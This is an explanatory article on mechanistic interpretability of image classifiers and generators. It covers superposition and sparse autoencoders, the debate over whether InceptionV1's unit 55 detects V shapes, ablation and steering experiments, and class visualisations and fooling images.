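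The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn readable features that don't correspond to parts of the network. If the dictionary had a fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder could describe the pair as one feature of strength 1, with a penalty of 0.1. If dogs and grass often occur together, it may therefore learn a "dog on grass" feature even though the network computes the two separately.

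*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports curve detectors that fill gaps between single channels. It also reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic units into features with narrower meanings, which is consistent with superposition. This result covers only some units in early layers, so it doesn't establish what unit 55 detects.

The extra curve detectors are informative because they came from a part of the network where single units already seemed to respond to only one kind of thing. *Curve Detectors* had concluded that the curve units have no meaningful secondary function. A layer can therefore have interpretable units and still represent something that no single unit represents. Anyone who says that units are enough must explain those intermediate curves as well as the mixtures of cats and cars.

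In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Thomas Fel, Binxu Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features to the vision transformer DINOv2 and examined which features were used for different tasks. The features useful for finding the boundaries of objects were boundary detectors. Those useful for estimating depth fell into three groups that resembled cues people use when looking with one eye.

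Classification relied partly on "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object, but only when that object is present. Someone who looked only at the active region would name such a feature after the background. Photographs of the same background without the object would reveal the mistake, because the feature would be inactive.

The researchers also found patterns that superposition of unrelated features doesn't readily explain. Some features were active very often, and the directions in the dictionary overlapped more than they would if training had spread them as far apart as possible. The patches of a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed position information.

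They therefore proposed that a patch of an image might be a mixture of, for example, 70% "rabbit" and 30% "cat" among animals, plus a mixture among colours and another among textures. The shares in each mixture are positive and add up to one. Attention produces this kind of mixture, because softmax gives each attention head a set of weights that add up to one, and the layer then adds the heads together. On this view, "rabbit" is a corner of a region rather than an endless line. An optimised image might go beyond that corner, but this would not make a patch more like a rabbit.

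The proposal is still a hypothesis. It fits the observations better than a strictly sparse list of unrelated features does, but other curved or connected structures could produce some of the same patterns.

### Colours on a surface and animals in motion

When a property varies continuously, as hue does, it is unclear how many features it involves. Suppose a layer represents hue as an angle on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Yellow, at 60 degrees, has activations of (0.5, 0.87), the same as red and green produce together when both are active at full strength.

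To determine whether the layer has three separate colour features or one curved family of hues, we need to look at the distribution of activations as well as the directions. Separate features are a reasonable description if activations from photographs cluster around three points and their sums, but if they fill the circle evenly, any choice of three is arbitrary.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* brings together findings that colours in image models lie on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and that the layout of objects in a picture reappears in the layout of activation space. A single unit or straight direction captures only part of such a surface.

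Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might describe a curved structure such as the hue circle. It might use many narrow features ("shattering"), such as 36 that each cover 10 degrees of the circle, or a few shared features that act as coordinates for the whole circle ("compact capture"). In practice, the researchers saw something in between ("dilution"), where a moderate number of features each cover a region and partly overlap.

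The orientation of a curve is also an angle, so the additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 may be pieces of one continuous family rather than separate concepts hidden among the units. A researcher could find the same detectors in either case, so finding them doesn't show which description is correct.

More recent methods look for groups of dimensions instead of single directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, describes a rabbit feature with several dimensions, in which the ears lie in one place and the face in another. In another such group, the activations moved in step with a wolf walking in a film. Balsam takes this to mean that the model tracks the animal, its parts and its position in space together. One film can't show how often this happens, but if the pattern is common, it could help explain how a layer remains sensitive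 to pose when some of its features are not.

### Unit 55 as a detector of V shapes

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026 and called it an informal working hypothesis. He had looked at the cat and car images for unit 55 hundreds of times. When he looked again and asked what single thing they might show, he saw that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car both form a V.

Other triggers support this. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* lists V-shaped flames and fox faces among the things that activate the unit. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose, and reports that round shapes suppress the unit. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

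Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. A dobermann and a snail are neither cats nor cars, so a unit with two unrelated triggers should not respond to them either. A bullet train is a vehicle and may simply look like a car. The flames and the pool table are better evidence because the unit's responses to them are hard to explain without the shape. Suppression by round shapes is further evidence, since there is no obvious reason for a unit that detects whiskers and headlights to respond less to a circle.

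A revision of 30 October moderated the claim. According to HeadTopics, the essay now states that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape underlies both. This is easier to reconcile with the old optimised images. If the unit responded only to V shapes, optimisation would have no reason to produce eyes, whiskers or shiny metal unless they helped form the V. The furry legs in *Zoom In* also need an explanation. Legs can form a V, but the unit would have to be responding to their shape and not their fur.

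In Cammarata's account, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, unit 55 is one of more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, many of the supposed mixtures are abstract in the sense of being general, since the same pose unit responds to both animals and machines. Their names were confusing because researchers kept trying to describe them with nouns.

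Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a comparison of units to gates, which let some information through and hold other information back. On this view, a unit that responds to V shapes could be useful to both cat and car detectors without itself detecting cats or cars.

### Growing units and retrained networks

Cammarata explains such units generally by a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit first responds to one thing, then to things that resemble it, then to things that resemble those. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the unit had two unrelated meanings. The idea had already appeared in a 2021 paper on units that respond to the same subject in photographs and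 in words.

Under superposition, unrelated things are good candidates to share a unit because they seldom occur together. Recursive generalization offers the opposite explanation, that things share a unit because the network treats them as similar.

Cammarata also tested whether InceptionV1's later layers were unavoidably hard to interpret. He and Olah had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer, which he blames on problems in the architecture, made worse by poor tools. He then retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret.

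He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that the smaller networks contained broader concepts. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate units for particular kinds. If superposition were a response to a shortage of units, we would expect the smaller networks to contain more arbitrary mixtures instead.

This is the most informative experiment in the essay because it changes the supposed cause and looks at the effect. Its measurement is weak because Cammarata decided what counted as easy to interpret, and "car" is a concept people already have a word for. A stricter version would ask people who had not seen the units to use his descriptions to predict how the units would respond to new photographs.

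The closest existing evidence, from experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, points the other way. People found none of the newer networks easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The experiments used a different measure, so they don't refute Cammarata's result, but they do mean we shouldn't expect every improvement in architecture to make units clearer.

Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, and the later layers were still messy. He tracked the units he found hardest to interpret and reports that they spread into neighbouring territory. This is direct evidence of how some units grow, but it can't show how unit 55 acquired its triggers, because a retrained network has different units.

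Most of the public argument has concerned language models. A preliminary audit of one such model, Qwen3-32B, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main function.

### Objections to calling the networks clean

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. He objected that the essay defines a unit with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

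This objection is especially strong against recursive generalization. A long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost any two things. A cat resembles a fox, a fox's face resembles a V, and a V resembles the corner of a table. An explanation that can be stretched to fit every new trigger after it is found rules nothing out. The V-shape account is better because it predicts that a round object should not excite the unit, but "a family of related things" needs a limit before anyone can test it.

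Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what he counts as one thing, and thinks that why things share a unit matters more than the count. That seems right as a research question, but it doesn't justify the comparison with older counts. thezvi points out that the two figures behind the apparent jump in the readability of language models, 1.7% and 90%, came from different measures.

Nanda also doubts that a readable unit gives a complete picture of a network. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a unit for pointed objects might have a quite different effect on later layers when a unit for socks is also active. This is close to the original idea of superposition, where the information lies in a combination. Labelling every unit would not rule out such combinations. To do that, a researcher has to examine what later layers read.

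Others were more dismissive. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. His estimate concerns how much of very large systems remains unexplained, so it has little bearing on whether unit 55 detects V shapes.

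*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It studied a language model and did not extend the vision experiments. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in, so a neuron with several jobs would show several groups. Most neurons had one group that was much more important than any other. But the paper describes some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", a more cautious conclusion than the essay's title suggests.

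They also used a better test than finding a theme in a neuron's strongest examples. An automated judge read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage the judge had not seen. A vague description should fail this test, because it would lead the judge to predict activity almost everywhere.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) distinguished what activates a neuron from what it contributes to the output. One neuron in their language model responded both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the biblical writer of John's Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron added the word "John". Anyone who labelled this neuron from its inputs alone could have called it polysemantic, although its effect was consistent. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone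 and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

This distinction could matter for vision too. Even if cat faces and car fronts excite unit 55 for different reasons, later layers might use it for one purpose. It is therefore worth examining the unit's incoming weights, the inputs that excite it and its outgoing weights separately.

### Predictions for new images

The competing accounts of unit 55 make different predictions about images that separate a V shape from cats and cars. The last column describes the position after the October revision:

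| New image | Unrelated triggers | V shape alone | V shape, plus cat and car details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a pointed outline | High | High | High |
| The same face with a rounded outline | High | Low | Lower |
| Car front reshaped to remove the V | High | Low | Lower |
| V-shaped flame | Low | High | Some response |
| V drawn in plain lines | Low | High | Some response |
| Snail's shell | Low | Low | Low |

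The second and third rows are the most useful because they keep the familiar object but remove the proposed cause. A researcher could gradually change the outline of a cat's face, leave the eyes and whiskers alone, and record the activation at each step. Cammarata and colleagues tested curve detectors in a similar way in 2020 by drawing curves with different angles and radii.

The flames, the pool table and the round shapes cover parts of this table. But if Cammarata found the flames by looking through images that excited the unit, they are not predictions, since the V-shape account might have been developed to fit them. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison, with images chosen in advance and activations for both the failures and the successes.

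If a unit comes to respond to a second kind of thing through recursive generalization, its responses spread by resemblance. Images intermediate between the two kinds should then usually excite it as well, and copies of the network saved during training should show its range widening step by step. Under superposition, the unit could begin responding to the second kind without any intermediate stage. Cammarata's observations of growing units support gradual widening, but he chose which units to follow. A random sample of units, judged by raters who did not know the order of the copies, would give a better estimate of how common gradual widening is.

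### Predictions for the weights that follow

Superposition also requires some later unit to recover the hidden feature. Suppose unit P responds to cars and to dogs facing left, unit Q responds to cars and to dogs facing right, and unit R responds to dogs facing either way. A later unit can extract "car" with weights of +1, +1 and −1:

| Image | P | Q | R | P + Q − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
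| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If InceptionV1 stored its car feature among dog units, the weights into later layers should contain patterns like this. If the units instead detect shapes or poses that dogs and cars share, we would expect both later dog units and later car units to use them, along with more specific evidence such as fur or wheels, and no unit would need to subtract evidence of dogs to detect a car.

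For the circuit in *Zoom In*, Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". He concludes that the car feature spread over dog units through ordinary generalization and composition. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require. This argument is stronger than the rereading of unit 55 because it relies on what the network does with the activations rather than on someone noticing a shape.

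Still, researchers could have missed a later layer that uses the combination through many small weights, which nobody fully understands even in the best-studied circuits. Removing the car information from the dog units would not by itself show whether later layers use the combination, because losing useful shape information would also lower the scores for cars. A convincing check would search all the weights into the next layers for patterns like P + Q − R and compare the result with the same search on randomly rearranged weights. No independent group appears to have published such a check.

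Applying the same method to unit 55 would involve listing the later units it excites or suppresses. A general V-shape detector should have strong weights to units for several kinds of pointed object, while a cat-and-car mixture should connect mostly to units that separate cats from cars. The evidence so far makes an arbitrary mixture less likely than it seemed in 2020, but it does not show that every unit in the network has one meaning. The additional curve detectors are still a good reason to look for features in combinations of units as well as in single units.

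## Raising and suppressing features inside the network

A researcher has three ways to test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. They can change the pixels until the stripes feature's activation rises, as in activation maximisation. They can leave the photograph alone, overwrite the activation with a higher value, and let the later layers compute from that. Or they can remove the feature by holding its activation at zero (ablation).

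Overwriting or deleting a feature inside the network tests whether the network uses it. The rest of the layer stays as it was, so any change in the output must come from that feature. Changing the pixels doesn't test this, because it changes thousands of other activations too. Painting stripes on a horse, for example, also raises features for strong contrast. If the zebra score then goes up, those other features could account for the whole increase.

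### A stripes feature and a zebra

Suppose the stripes feature is in the final layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of features. Its weight is 1.5 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse". A photograph of a horse gives it an activation of 0.2, and "horse" leads by 1:

| Stripes feature | Horse logit | Zebra logit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Raised to 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Deleted | 6.0 | 4.7 |

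Raising the feature adds 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 to the zebra logit, so "zebra" now leads by 1.7. If these were the only two classes, the probability of "zebra" would rise from 27% to 85%. Deleting the feature changes little because it was barely active. In a photograph of a zebra where the feature had an activation of 2.0, deleting it would lower the zebra logit by 3.

Raising the feature has side effects if it has other connections. If its weight for "horse" were 0.5, raising it would also add 0.9 to the horse logit, and the zebra's lead would shrink to 0.8. The chosen value also matters, because if no photograph takes the feature above 1, setting it to 2.0 shows how later layers respond to an input they never normally receive.

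### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used deletion to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured a unit's selectivity by comparing its average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

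A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. Researchers then deleted units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

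Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that activation maximisation might mislead because it draws attention to them. They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels. They found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as units were removed, so a network can depend heavily on single units without having learned anything general.

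The result seemed to undermine much of the work on single units. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that it depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or for each category. They deleted a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 categories lowers overall accuracy by just 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

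Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. A unit's selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well, but the overall damage poorly.

### Removing what makes a ski resort

In 2020, Bau and colleagues deleted groups of units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 network for places. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much deleting each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places. The four most important turned out to be the ones that their automatic labelling had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured these results on new ones:

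| Units deleted | Ski resorts against other places | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. Twenty units therefore provide nearly all the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and recognition of the other classes barely depends on them. Deleting the top 20 units for each class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

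This fits the findings of both Morcos and Zhou. Each class depends on a small set of units, so deleting one unit hardly affects an average over hundreds of classes. The selectivity index can also undervalue an important unit. A snow detector might help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, but it would score lower than a unit for just one of them. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes were also the easiest to match to a concept. This suggests that the network shares general features between categories instead of building each category separately.

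The researchers also examined adversarial images that made the network classify ski resorts as bedrooms. The altered pixels lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Over more than 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those found to be important to the original and new classes when deleted. A bed unit can therefore push the network towards "bedroom" even when nothing in the picture looks like a bed.

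### What deletion can miss

Deleting an important unit can make it look unimportant if another unit does the same job. Suppose two units that respond to snow each add 2 to the score for "ski resort", which leads by 3. Deleting either one cuts the lead to 1, so the answer doesn't change, but deleting both puts "ski resort" behind by 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) says such redundancy may explain why studies of single units reached conflicting conclusions.

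The value that replaces the activation also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation hurt performance more than holding them at zero. This is probably because zero is a normal value after a ReLU and usually means the feature is absent, whereas the average gives every image a weak signal for the feature.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a further limitation of deleting a unit, which is that the network was trained with the unit present. Deletion shows how much the finished network depends on the unit, but not whether a network could have learned the task without it. To study that question, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. In a follow-up study, they found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural kinds of image damage. A trained network can therefore depend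 on selective units even when they aren't the best way to solve the task.

### Adding doors to generated churches

The effect of raising a feature is easier to see in a network that outputs images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which learns to turn random numbers into images that are hard to distinguish from real photographs. A door unit in a generator can only help produce a door, not detect one, because the image doesn't exist yet.

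Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, measured this influence by forcing a set of units *U* on and off. Another program then marked which pixels showed the object *c*. The average causal effect is the difference between the two results:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

If trees cover 12% of the pixels with the units forced on and 2% with them forced off, the effect is 10 percentage points. The published measure also adjusts for how common each object is. Most objects depended on several units, so the researchers searched for sets of units with a large joint effect.

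In the 2020 paper's generator of outdoor church scenes, deleting the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Forcing 20 door units to activate added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one. This worked especially well where there was already a window, but almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

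The effect of raising a feature therefore depends on the other features around it, rather than being a fixed patch of added pixels. A single later unit could produce this behaviour. For example, a unit that helps to draw a door might compute max(0, *d* + *w* − 1.5), where *d* is the door feature and *w* is a feature for walls. Its output is 0.5 when both features are at 1, but 0 when the door feature is at 1 and there is no wall. A car detector that requires both windows and wheels uses the same arithmetic.

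The experiment doesn't establish that the generator contains such a rule. The tree units around the chosen spot may have been strong enough to overwhelm 20 door units. Either way, the context changes the effect, and a picture of what one unit prefers can't show that.

### Editing sparse features in a classifier

Instead of single units, more recent work changes features from sparse autoencoders. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used them to edit a network permanently. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 computes just before its class scores. The network sorted photographs into ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. The edit rescales each final weight according to how much the chosen feature contributes to the activation that the weight multiplies:

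$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\, \max\big(0,\ 1 \pm \alpha\, |c_j|\big)$$

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from activation *j* to class *i*, *c*ⱼ is the feature's contribution to that activation, and α is the strength of the edit. With a weight of 2, a contribution of 0.5 and α = 1, suppression reduces the weight to 1 and enhancement raises it to 3.

Flovik tried this on a photograph that contained both a church and a golf ball, which the network had classified as a church. Suppressing the main church feature changed the classification to "golf ball", and so did enhancing the golf ball feature. On the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero but barely affected the other classes.

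He also calculated how strong an edit must be to cancel a class's score. For example, if the activations that the feature contributes to add 4 to the score and everything else subtracts 1, the score starts at 3. If |*c*| is 0.5 for those activations and 0 for the rest, the score reaches zero at α = 1.5, because 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A low threshold means the class relies heavily on one feature. For a vision transformer, the answer usually changed well before the score reached zero, because another class scored higher.

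Using a feature to switch off a whole class is weak evidence that the feature has been understood, because Flovik got almost the same result by adapting ROME, a method that edits weights using a single example and no sparse features. Suppressing a "tower" feature, which was active for both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps, was more informative. It lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy for churches. Flovik suggests that the network can still recognise churches from other features, such as steeples and stained glass. That is plausible, and suppressing those features as well would test it.

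Accuracy for chain saws also rose slightly when he suppressed the tower feature and fell when he enhanced it. He concluded that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws. But the formula rescales every weight from the affected activations, including the part of their influence that comes from other features, so those features could also explain the change. Side effects were larger on a dataset with 100 classes, where more features are shared.

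### Steering CLIP

Because CLIP matches images with captions, researchers can steer one of its features and see which words the image then matches. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set a feature to a very high value, 150, in every patch of an image and compared CLIP's probabilities for about 5,000 concepts before and after. They measured steerability by summing the squared changes in these probabilities. The score is close to 1 if nearly all the probability moves to one new concept, and about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten.

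Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". Others had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds of concepts. Joseph and colleagues suggest that those features might work only in combination, or that the vocabulary lacked the right word. Setting a feature to 150 may also push the network far outside its normal range.

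A similar share of ordinary units was steerable. But when the researchers sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the units, the features promoted about 550 concepts and the units about 50. Much of this difference could arise because the autoencoder has many more features than the layer has units. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted concepts are related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that promotes two kinds of dog.

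Suppressing features for land and water also improved CLIP's performance on a test where the background can mislead a bird classifier. Such corrections worked best in the middle layers.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP without choosing a concept. It adjusts the features that are most active in CLIP's summary of an image, a little like DeepDream but without changing any pixels. With a large version of CLIP, this improved classification on all three datasets tested. A smaller version, which had more room to improve, gained more.

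### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

A change in a class score shows that a feature matters but not what it represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore convert the edited activations back into an image. They multiply a feature's activation *z* in a patch by a factor γ and add only the resulting change to the patch's original activations *h*:

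$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

The vector *w* is the feature's direction. If *z* is 2, setting γ to 0 subtracts 2*w*, which removes the feature, and setting γ to 4 adds 6*w*. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is mainly active. A separate decoder then produces a picture.

One feature was active on photographs of birds with pale tail feathers, but it could have been responding to the tail's pose or to the birds being in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to the colour.

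To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features from each dataset. It then had to choose which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. These are its scores for features of DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

| Evidence | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 74.1% |
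| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and edited pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures helped with birds, where small details matter, but not with ImageNet. Adding ordinary photographs that barely activate the feature helped more in both cases. The evaluator was a program, so the scores don't measure how much people would learn.

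A more basic problem is that the pictures don't always show the intended change. When Gu and colleagues ran them back through the network, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The figure was 87.0% for features of the network's summary of the whole image, which they controlled by changing many patch features together. Strong edits also changed unrelated features. The decoder may have failed to render the feature or may have added details that usually accompany it, so a picture is useful evidence about a feature only if running it back through the network confirms the intended change.

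## What a class image shows about a category

A class image is produced by activation maximisation with a class logit as the target. Ideally it would show everything that counts towards a class such as "dumbbell" or "wok", including features nobody thought to test. Editing a feature inside a network also tests whether that feature affects a class, but a researcher first has to suspect that it does.

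Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made what they believed were the first such images for an ImageNet classifier. They started the search from the average training photograph and penalised the sum of squared pixel differences from it, so the penalty pulls every image back towards that average. They described the result as the network's "notion of a class", which assumes that the image with the highest score also shows what the network has learned about the category.

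### Dumbbells with arms

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues published class images for "dumbbell" that showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully learned what defines a dumbbell, and guessed that its training images might never have shown one without an arm holding it.

The logit formula offers a less drastic explanation. Suppose the final layer has a feature for weight plates, with a weight of 2.0 for "dumbbell", and a feature for arms, with a weight of 1.2:

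| Image | Logit for "dumbbell" |
|---|---|
| Arm alone | 1.2 |
| Dumbbell alone | 2.0 |
| Dumbbell with an arm | 3.2 |

Ascent on the logit adds the arm because the arm raises the total. It would do so even if the arm's weight were only 0.1, so the image is poor evidence of how much arms matter. The network may not need the arm, since if the best competing class scores 1.5, it still recognises a dumbbell on a rack, and an arm alone isn't enough for it to predict "dumbbell".

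The weight could be positive even if most of the training photographs showed no arm. If 40% of dumbbell photographs include an arm, compared with one in six of all other photographs, the odds of an arm are 2 to 3 for dumbbells and 1 to 5 elsewhere, a ratio of 3.33. A simple classifier that treats each feature as independent evidence sets the feature's weight to the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 1.2. Its class image would include an arm even though 60% of its dumbbell training photographs showed no arm.

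Mordvintsev and colleagues were right that the image reveals something a high accuracy figure would hide. It shows that arms count as evidence for "dumbbell", which is a weaker claim than that the network represents arms as part of dumbbells.

### Several appearances in one image

Simonyan and colleagues noticed that a single class image captured different aspects of how a class looks. The resulting image may not resemble any member of the class. For example, a photograph labelled "grocery store" may show a shopfront or rows of vegetables. If each adds 2 to the class score, a photograph of either one scores 2, while an image that mixes them scores 4. The search for a high-scoring image therefore favours mixtures that rarely appear in photographs.

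In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune separated the different appearances of a class. They grouped the class's training photographs by their activations in a late layer, averaged a few photographs from the middle of each group, and started a separate search from each average. For one class, this gave several distinct images, such as a shopfront from one starting point and produce from another.

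The method shows that very different pictures can score highly for the same class, which a single image would not show. It is weaker evidence that the network itself sorts grocery stores into these types, because the researchers chose the number of groups and started each search with colours and a rough layout taken from real photographs.

### Unrecognisable images with high scores

The same three researchers had already shown in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) that a high-scoring image can look very different from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which works without gradients, to search for images that AlexNet would classify with high confidence. The program stores the best image found so far for each class, randomly changes one of them, and keeps the new version if it scores higher than the stored image for any class.

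In one version, the program changed pixels individually. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the program had found static-like images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. In the other version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, though most people would not have recognised these images either.

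The method that generated the patterned images had earlier produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could name, when people instead of AlexNet chose which images to keep. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for such pictures and did not set out to fool the network.

The pattern in an image often makes sense once someone knows the label. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Each contained something that distinguishes its class from others but lacked most of what is typical of that class. Many images repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. This suggests that the network relied more on adding up local evidence than on the object's overall structure.

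The researchers also repeated the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues, which had produced images with recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Without the regularisation penalty, the method produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding the penalty made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

### The region a class occupies

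Nguyen and colleagues explained these results by the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as AlexNet, estimates the probability of a label given an image. It divides the space of all possible images among its classes, and a class's region may be much larger than the part its training photographs occupy. A generative model that also estimates how probable the image is could assign a low probability to a field of static, because it is unlike any photograph.

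A classifier with two classes and one feature shows how an image can get a higher confidence than any real photograph would. Let *s* be the amount of red stitching in an image, and suppose the score for "baseball" exceeds the other class's score by 4*s* − 2. A photograph of a baseball, with *s* = 1, gives a lead of 2 and a probability of 88%. An image with three times as much stitching gives a lead of 10 and a probability of 99.995%. No baseball has that much stitching, but the formula doesn't lower the score for the excess. The classifier also has to choose one of its classes, so high confidence means only that the image fits "baseball" much better than the alternatives.

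Some of the patterns worked on more than one network, while the rest depended on details of a single network. A second AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave the same label to about 64% of the ImageNet images evolved on the first, and vice versa. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the share was 17 to 21%, depending on which network the images came from.

Teaching networks to reject fooling images had mixed results. The researchers added a "fooling images" class to a small classifier of handwritten digits and retrained it 15 times, but evolution still found new images that it labelled with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable computer-generated patterns to the new class. It had learned to detect the style of the images, so the experiment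 doesn't show that its starfish and baseball regions had shrunk to fit real starfish and baseballs.

Dogs and cats were unusually hard to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. ImageNet's many breeds may have led the network to devote more units to these animals, or the evolutionary algorithm may have had trouble finding an image that scored high for one breed and low for all the similar ones. If the second explanation is right, the range of images the network assigns to a class depends partly on which other classes are in the label set.

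### Mapping the activations of a million photographs

A search for the highest score can end far from any photograph. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, began with activations that photographs actually produce. They made an atlas of a layer of InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run one million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
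2. Use a program called UMAP to place these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. For each cell, search for an image that produces activations in the direction of that average.

The target in step 4 multiplies the usual measure of a direction's strength by how closely the activations align with that direction. An image with a strength of 8 and a match of 0.9 scores 7.2, so it ranks above one with a strength of 10 and a match of 0.5, which scores 5. This makes it harder for the search to reach a high score by exciting everything at once.

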